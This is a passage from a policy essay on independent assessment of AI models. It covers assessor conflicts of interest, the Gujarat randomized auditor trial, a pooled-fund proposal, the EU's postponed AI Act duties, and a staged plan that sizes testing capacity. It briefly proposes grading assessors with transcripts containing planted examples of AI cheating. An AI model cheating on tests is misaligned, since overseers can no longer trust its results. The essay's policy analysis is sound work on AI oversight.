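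Leniency was one cause. Another was that the agencies' models assumed house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, a mistake that an agency under no commercial pressure could also have made. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without a comparable disaster in ordinary company bonds, probably because thousands of companies issued bonds and an agency could lose one as a client without losing much revenue. In the mortgage business, a handful of banks supplied most of the work. Frontier AI looks much more like the mortgage business, because an assessor that loses one developer may lose a third of its market.

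Shopping around for an assessor can distort results even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each of three assessors independently has a 30% chance of finding a borderline model acceptable. A developer that must accept the first verdict has a 30% chance of a favorable one, but a developer that can ask all three and publish the best has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³). Over several years, strict assessors will also lose clients to lenient ones, so the market can become more lenient without anyone deciding to lower their standards.

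### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years.

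The researchers put about half the plants into the new system at random and left the rest as they were. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

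Auditors in the old system reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, or fine airborne dust, while the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

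The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random throughout the state.

The finding about incentives probably carries over to AI. Under the old system, an auditor in Gujarat gained little by reporting accurately, and an AI assessor that wants a second contract is in much the same position. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. A government that copied the random assignment but skipped the repeat measurements might get a much smaller benefit.

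AI testing lacks some of these conditions. The dust coming out of a chimney has a definite concentration and a legal limit, so an engineer who measures it again can show that an auditor was wrong. Two honest AI testing laboratories can get different scores because one is better at drawing out what a model can do, and paying them for agreement could punish the better one. A government could instead base such pay on tests with known answers, such as transcripts with planted examples of cheating.

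Random assignment also works best with many plants and many auditors. Perhaps only three or four organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and one or two of them may already work for the developer. Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator could act on them. Without a regulator able to do the same for AI, better audits would give the public better information but might not change what developers do.

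### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose applying the same separation to AI assessors. Developers would have to pay into a fund, in advance and on a sliding scale, and a fund administrator would choose and pay the assessors. The administrator would belong to the body that approves assessors but have its own governors, with no places for developers or assessors. A public authority would approve the administrator's budget and fees, and an independent auditor would audit its accounts every year.

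The process would work as follows:

1. The administrator describes the assessment, and approved assessors submit plans for carrying it out.
2. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects any plan with inadequate methods, security, expertise or staffing. It compares prices only among the rest.
3. If several assessors qualify, the committee rotates the work or holds a competition under published rules.
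4. The developer can object to an assessor that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a necessary qualification. It can't pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the assessor has collected its data and when it delivers the final report.

An assessor would get no bonus for a favourable result. It would also get none for finding more faults, because an assessor paid per fault could fill its report with trivial ones.

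The fund would also reserve money for repeat assessments and incident investigations, which neither the developers nor the original assessor could block. Other accounts would pay for administration, public reports, and grants for shared test methods and new assessors. The grants could ease the shortage of assessors, although training a new one would take years.

The proposal draws on several older schemes. Its sliding scale resembles that of the International Accord, under which clothing brands jointly pay for work to make garment factories safer. Three other precedents, from auditing, medicines and banking, each support a different part of the proposal. Since 2002 American law has made listed companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. This shows that a compulsory levy can work, but the levy funds the inspectors, and each company still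 chooses and pays its own auditor.

Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. In fiscal 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The companies have no say in who examines their products, but the examiners are government employees, so the agency doesn't have to divide work among competing firms.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to have a review by a "skilled person". The authority can appoint the reviewer itself and make the bank pay, which is closer to what Kalkar and colleagues want. But it orders these reviews when it has a particular concern, and it sometimes lets the bank appoint the reviewer. Gujarat's trial is a better precedent than any of these schemes because it combined a central fund with assigned private auditors.

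A pooled fund also has drawbacks. An assessor that has never worked with a developer needs time to learn its systems, and a committee that takes a month to choose an assessor could delay a launch or make its choice too late. Assigning assessors for three years at a time would reduce both problems while still ending the relationship before assessor and developer became too close. The fund would also need a new law, because the current laws in California and Illinois let developers choose and pay their own assessors.

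### Does a levy create a new dependence?

Critics of levies argue that an agency funded by an industry will start to protect it. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, for example, relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of its income. A Senate investigation (2011) found that the office's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years, but that the office had failed to make the bank correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office.

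The Office of Thrift Supervision and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) both got their money from banks, but the FDIC pressed for tougher treatment of Washington Mutual. A bank could stop paying the Office of Thrift Supervision by switching to another type of charter, but it had to pay the FDIC for deposit insurance whichever supervisor it chose. The FDIC would also bear the losses if the bank failed. Industry funding seems much more dangerous to an agency when the payers can leave.

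A developer couldn't escape a compulsory national levy by choosing another regulator, but it could still lobby over the terms. Congress must renew the drug fees every five years, and before each renewal the Food and Drug Administration negotiates targets with the industry, including review deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed the analysis. Even so, a law on AI assessment should not let the companies that pay the levy negotiate how long an assessment may take.

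Voluntary contributions create a stronger dependence. Meta initially put $130 million, to cover six years, into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board relies on the company for more. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will also rely on company contributions. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from AISI, but planning it around the two companies' gifts may make the government more reluctant to confront either of them over a bad test result.

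In the worked example, Ash would pay 60% of the budget under a levy on AI revenue. A legislature might reasonably cap any company's share at 40%, which would reduce Ash's fee to $40 million. If Birch and Cedar had to cover the missing $20 million in proportion to their revenue, Birch's fee would rise to $45 million, above the cap, so it would be better to cover the gap from taxes. The Health Effects Institute, an American organisation that studies air pollution, already combines money from the government and the motor industry, and keeps its funders apart from the committees that review its research.

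The law should also stop governments from using a levy to replace public money. The US drug regulator, for example, can collect fees from companies only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set minimum. For AI, taxes could pay for the national laboratory and its secret work, and the levy could pay for private assessors. A reserve worth a year's spending would let both continue if a developer challenged its levy bill in court or Congress failed to pass a budget on time.

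## Which to build first, capacity or legal duties

A levy can start paying assessors as soon as a law takes effect, but training enough of them takes years, so a government has to decide what to do first. It can build capacity (the people, methods and laboratories that testing needs) and write legal duties later. It can write the duties first and expect companies and assessors to catch up. Or it can pass a law whose duties start on a later date and build capacity in the meantime.

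### Britain built the laboratory

In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the first step was to understand the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and that this would "then inform our regulatory framework". The argument is sensible, because legislators who can't measure a danger may write the wrong rule, and a law takes longer to correct than a test.

The first half of the plan worked. AISI has tested more than 30 models, found weaknesses that developers then fixed, and written software that other institutes use. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, November 2025) called it the only well-resourced institute of its kind.

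The second half has gone slowly. In July 2024 a new government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but no such law has followed, and the government proposed no new powers until October 2026.

On balance, the institute probably made it easier for Britain to put off a law for three years, and then made it harder to keep putting it off. When anyone asked for statutory powers, ministers could answer that the institute was already testing models and that developers cooperated with it. But its findings also strengthened the case for a law, including one with a power to delay launches. Britain might have avoided a law even without the institute, because the government also wanted investment from AI companies.

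The delay made it harder for AISI to test new models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) reported that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it requested to their latest models. A law could have required that access in 2024 without any extra testers. But developers have fixed faults without being ordered to, so the report goes too far when it concludes that testing means little unless the state can block a release.

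### The EU wrote the duties

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, before most of the standards and authorities it relied on existed. The argument for passing the law first is that it gives everyone a reason to start work. A standards committee knows what its standard is for, and a certification firm can expect customers.

The results differed between two parts of the same law. Duties on developers of frontier models began on time in August 2025. The AI Office gained its investigatory powers a year later and used them within a month. This part of the law needed one office, a code of practice and the attention of a few companies.

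The other part covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants and AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. It needed technical standards, authorities in 27 countries and, for some systems, notified bodies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this part. Duties for systems that the AI Act lists by their use, including hiring software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have started.

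#### Why the EU postponed them

According to the regulation's preamble, the date was postponed because standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities were late, and because keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than was justified.

The lack of standards was probably the most important reason. A company can obey the AI Act without them, but must then work out for itself how accurate or secure a system has to be. When the Commission consulted companies in 2025, those developing AI named the lack of standards and guidance more often than any other obstacle.

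A second delay arose because some member states were slow to appoint authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and a week before it some had not finished, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. A country can't approve notified bodies without the right authority. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that this was holding up firms that wanted to assess medical AI.

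The shortage of notified bodies explains less of the postponement. Apart from biometric systems, the systems listed by use don't need a notified body, so a lack of outside assessors can't be why the makers of hiring software got another 16 months.

The shortage matters much more for products. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to member states, warned of a "risk of a gap" in notified bodies when the rules started. The final law lets a firm apply once for approval under several product laws. It also lets notified bodies that already work under those laws assess AI, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This will help manufacturers that want an early certificate, but the permission expires in January 2028, about six months before the product duties begin. Assessors will need full approval under the AI Act by the time those duties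 apply.

### The medical device precedent

The EU had already been through this with medical devices. It adopted stricter rules in 2017 and gave the industry until 2020 to prepare, then added a year because of the pandemic. Notified bodies had to qualify again under the new rules. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, counts 18 approved bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021 and 36 in 2022.

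They faced an enormous amount of work. In April 2022 manufacturers still held 25,034 valid certificates under the old rules, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2025). That November, McCarty (2022), in *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing*, reported that more than 17,000 certificates would expire by the end of 2024. The figures below, from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), are running totals under the new rules:

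| Date | Applications | Certificates issued | Applications per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 | 8.2 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 4.1 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 3.2 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 2.7 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 1.8 |

Between October 2022 and October 2024 the notified bodies issued about 8,500 certificates, half the number that had been due to expire. Manufacturers didn't need to replace every old certificate, because some of them discontinued products and one application can lead to several certificates. Even so, the original deadline would have forced many devices off the market, including some that hospitals needed. In 2023 the EU extended it to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device.

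Capacity did grow. In the year to October 2025, the notified bodies issued about 7,000 certificates, nearly four times the rate of mid-2022, although the number of bodies had risen by less than half, to about 52. Existing bodies must have become much more productive, but the increase is smaller than it looks because many certificates were reissues. By February 2026, almost nine years after the EU adopted the rules, the bodies had issued only about 9,700 first-time certificates.

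The number of approved bodies is also a poor guide to capacity. Two of Team-NB's 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates by the end of 2025, while 33 had each issued fewer than 300.

More assessors would have solved only part of the problem. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* summarises a survey in which 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to certify a company's quality system and product together. On average, manufacturers accounted for 58% of the time and notified bodies for 42%. Incomplete applications were the most common reason for refusal.

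The extension made manufacturers prepare, because to qualify they had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign a contract by that September. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest four-month increase in the series. The AI postponement doesn't appear to set comparable interim deadlines, so companies could easily put off preparing until 2028.

If AI in products takes as long to certify as medical devices do, a manufacturer that needs a certificate by 2 August 2028 should sign a contract with an assessor between February and July 2027. For biometric systems due in December 2027, the equivalent window was June to November 2026, which has already passed. Some manufacturers will be able to assess themselves under official standards, and AI assessments may be quicker. But assessors still have to be ready at least a year before the postponed deadlines.

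### California and Illinois set dates

A legal duty with a future start date is meant to combine the advantages of building capacity first and imposing duties first. Companies and assessors know in advance what the law will require, and no company breaks the law merely because there are no assessors to hire. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, and California will ban unregistered AI audits from 2029.

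Neither state's scheme has produced a compulsory audit yet, but people have begun to prepare. In its commentary on Mondaq, the law firm advises auditors to start writing their procedures now, because California's law has no grace period. Governor Newsom has also brought forward the state's deadlines for approving assessors, while the EU has postponed its deadlines.

California's criteria and register should be ready by the end of 2027, which happens to be just before the first Illinois audits. A developer in Illinois could then choose an assessor that California had approved, although Illinois doesn't require this. Virginia has been more cautious. Kalkar and colleagues report that an April 2026 law there directs a state commission to study whether independent verification organisations would be feasible and useful.

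This order can also leave too few assessors. The medical device rules had a future start date too, and after four years' notice there were only about 25 notified bodies. Illinois has allowed less than two years, though it has far fewer companies to audit.

### How many assessors?

A government can estimate how much capacity a duty needs before it chooses a date:

assessors needed = developers × assessments a year × person-months each / working months a year

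Suppose a law requires two assessments a year for each of five developers, and each assessment takes 60 person-months, or ten people for six months. After holidays and training, an assessor might spend ten months a year on assessments. The assessments would then require 5 × 2 × 60 / 10 = 60 assessors.

Sixty person-months is plausible for a broad assessment. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, which covers one kind of risk, uses six people for four months, or 24 person-months.

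The answer changes a great deal with the inputs. The last four rows below are for high-risk systems, where each product replaces a developer in the sum. The inputs are illustrations, not forecasts:

| What the law covers | Number | Assessments a year | Person-months each | Assessors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest frontier developers | 5 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| The same, examined twice as thoroughly | 5 | 2 | 120 | 120 |
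| More frontier developers | 15 | 2 | 60 | 180 |
| High-risk systems, every year | 5,000 | 1 | 3 | 1,500 |
| High-risk systems, every four years | 5,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 375 |
| Only the most dangerous tenth, every year | 500 | 1 | 3 | 150 |
| High-risk systems, every year, with longer checks | 5,000 | 1 | 6 | 3,000 |

For high-risk systems, the most important decision is which ones need an outside assessor. The EU lets most makers of listed systems assess themselves. If it had required yearly outside assessments for every listed system, even the new dates would probably be unrealistic.

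The sum gives an average, but assessments don't arrive evenly. If a developer can wait only three months, an assessment that takes 60 person-months requires 20 people. If all five developers release models in the same quarter, the testing body needs 100 people at once. Assessors also aren't interchangeable, since a specialist in cyberattacks can't replace a missing biologist.

The same formula helps to set a start date. If a country has 20 people who can assess frontier models and needs 60, it will have enough in just under three years if the number grows by half each year. If it has 100 people who can assess high-risk systems and needs 1,500, the same growth rate takes nearly seven years. A single start date for both duties would be too late for frontier models or too early for high-risk systems.

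Sixty people is a lot compared with AISI's technical staff of a little over 100. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with the staff of frontier companies. If a new duty lets private assessors raise their fees and salaries, they may recruit from the national body, leaving the state with fewer people able to check their work. A government should therefore count its own testers separately from the 60.

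### Do duties create the market?

People who want legal duties first argue that nobody trains assessors for customers who may never come. Experience with medical devices supports this argument, because the numbers of applications and certificates both grew greatly once manufacturers needed the new certificates. The jump in applications in 2024 is especially good evidence because it came around a deadline.

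A market for AI assessments has also started to grow without a legal duty. OpenAI and Anthropic hired embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, and six companies agreed to appoint external auditors by the end of the year. But these steps followed a series of alarming incidents and pressure from the White House. Two of OpenAI's contracts last only a few weeks or months, and a small firm that hired and trained ten people on that basis would take a considerable risk. A legal requirement for yearly audits would give it a more reliable income.

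So duties probably do create a market for assessors, but slowly, and demand for assessments doesn't guarantee their quality. A developer that only needs a signed report may look for the cheapest one. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on the state of the assessor market and its independence from the AI industry. This is a useful precaution because it would give legislators some evidence of whether the duty was producing real competition or a few firms tied to their clients.

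### Paper compliance or a queue

People who want capacity first reply that if there is a duty but no assessors, companies file the right documents while nobody checks whether their products are safe. Kalkar and colleagues warn that a lucrative evaluation industry could reduce its work to checklists. The PIP breast implant case is an example of the harm that can result.

But the shortage of notified bodies after 2017 mainly produced a queue. Governments made it harder to become a notified body, and manufacturers couldn't sell under the new rules without a certificate. Notified bodies with more work than they could handle had little reason to attract customers with easy assessments. The queue caused its own problems. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of EU device companies had cut their product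 ranges to cope with the complexity of the rules.

How strictly a country approves assessors largely determines which of the two problems it gets. If approval is strict, a shortage of assessors causes delays, and industry presses for an extension. If anyone can do the work, there is no visible shortage, so a bad scheme can look successful. Illinois is closer to the second case because it doesn't approve auditors in advance.

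The risk of paper compliance is a much weaker objection to duties that don't need an assessor. A developer can report a serious incident, keep its test records or give a national laboratory access to a model whether or not an audit profession exists, so a government doesn't have to build that profession before imposing these duties.

### The price of waiting

If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every eight months, then after a 16-month delay to the legal duty, models would be able to complete tasks four times as long. Testing capacity has to grow over the same period to keep up, because longer tasks need larger token budgets and more skilled testers.

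This calculation doesn't apply directly to the EU's delay, which affects the rules for hiring software and medical products rather than the duties on frontier models. That delay leaves people without the new protections for longer. A better standard published in autumn 2027 won't help someone whom a faulty system wrongly rejected for a job early that year.

The delay can also have effects after it ends. Under the European Union's transitional rules, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling that type without new certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could therefore rush a product out in November 2027 to avoid the rules. Software that needs frequent updates is more likely to lose this exemption than a machine whose design stays the same for ten years.

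Waiting to legislate also has benefits. A legal test written in 2023 would probably have relied on question sets that are now too easy for models. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by enacting lasting duties early, such as access and record-keeping, and leaving detailed test methods to rules that officials can revise.

### An order in four stages

The evidence suggests starting both at once, with only those duties that existing capacity can support. This is one way to divide the work for frontier models:

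| Stage | Duties in force | Capacity to build | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access | Developers give the national body access to models, keep test records and report serious incidents | A state laboratory | It has tested a new model from every covered developer, and a foreign laboratory using the same protocol has got a similar result |
| 2. Trial audits | Developers also publish their safety rules; the law sets a date for compulsory audits | A few provisionally approved assessors, who audit volunteers | At least three independent assessors have found most of the faults planted in practice tests, and together they have 25% more staff time than the capacity sum requires |
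| 3. Compulsory audits | The largest developers have a yearly audit | More assessors, and officials to read every report | Two yearly rounds have finished on time, and repeat checks have found serious errors in fewer than one report in ten |
| 4. Wider duties | Smaller developers have audits; for a few well-understood dangers, a model must pass a test before release | Agreed pass marks and a fast appeals process | Officials review each test every year and withdraw it if it no longer measures the danger |

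The thresholds are matters of judgement, and a legislature could reasonably choose others if it does so in advance. The tests should also measure finished work, because the number of approved firms was a poor measure of capacity for medical devices.

Stage 1 would have filled the main gap in Britain's approach at little extra cost. It also keeps developers from manipulating the test by withholding models. If a developer won't give a laboratory a model to test, the government should enforce the access duty and not treat the refusal as a reason to delay the next stage.

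In stage 2, the practice audits would show how many person-months an assessment takes, so officials could replace the guesses in the capacity sum. Assessors should also say when no reliable method exists for a question, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in further obligations as methods improve, which is the reason for leaving release conditions until stage 4. A government would need a separate emergency power from the beginning to deal with immediate dangers before then.

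#### A date or a condition?

The European Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus tied the start of the EU's duties to readiness. Once the Commission decided that enough standards and guidance were available, the duties would have started six months later for systems listed by use and 12 months later for products. The proposal also set final dates, after which the duties would apply in any case. The adopted law kept those dates and dropped the link to readiness.

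Fixed dates are easier to plan for than duties that start only when a condition is met, such as the completion of a standard. A condition can also reward delay, since a company that dislikes the duty and sits on the standards committee might delay the standard. But a date on its own can arrive before anyone is ready, as it did with medical devices, and legislators may then postpone all the duties at the last minute.

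It is better to combine fixed start dates with a test of the country's capacity. The law would set a date for each stage, and an independent audit office would publish the test results 18 months before it. If the country passed, the duty could start early, with a year's notice. If it failed, the government could postpone the duty once, by up to a year, and only for developers that had applied to an assessor and prepared their documents.

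After that, lawmakers should reduce the duty to fit the available capacity rather than drop it. If the duty needs 60 assessors and there are only 30, the law could at first require one assessment a year instead of two, or cover only the most capable models. The national laboratory could also do the most urgent assessments itself. The EU's Digital Omnibus sets a precedent for this by making the Commission responsible for checking certain systems under the AI Office's supervision before they go on sale.

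#### A small country's version

A small country may have no frontier developer, so the first version of the capacity sum gives zero. But its hospitals, schools and ministries still use AI. If its public services use 40 high-risk systems, and each needs an assessment of three person-months every two years, the country needs 40 × 0.5 × 3 / 10 = 6 assessors.

A smaller country could start with a team of five to ten people who can read foreign test reports and check models in the local language. The only legal duty at this stage would be for developers that sell to the government to hand over the safety reports they already give to larger countries. This takes developers little extra work, so they are unlikely to withdraw from the market. The country could move to the next stage once its team had reproduced part of a foreign evaluation and tested a system that a public service uses.

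In the second stage, the country could accept assessors that a larger country has approved, and in the third it could require an assessment before a ministry buys a high-risk system. Government purchasing is a convenient place to start because the state can refuse to buy a product without banning it. The country should move to the third stage only when at least two approved assessors are willing to work there and can test in its language. If none can test in its language, it should train local people to do that testing first and leave the rest of the work to foreign firms.

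A small EU member state needs to do even less itself, because a certificate from a notified body in one member state is valid in all of them. It still has to appoint its national authority on time, and it needs a few people who can recognise a bad certificate.
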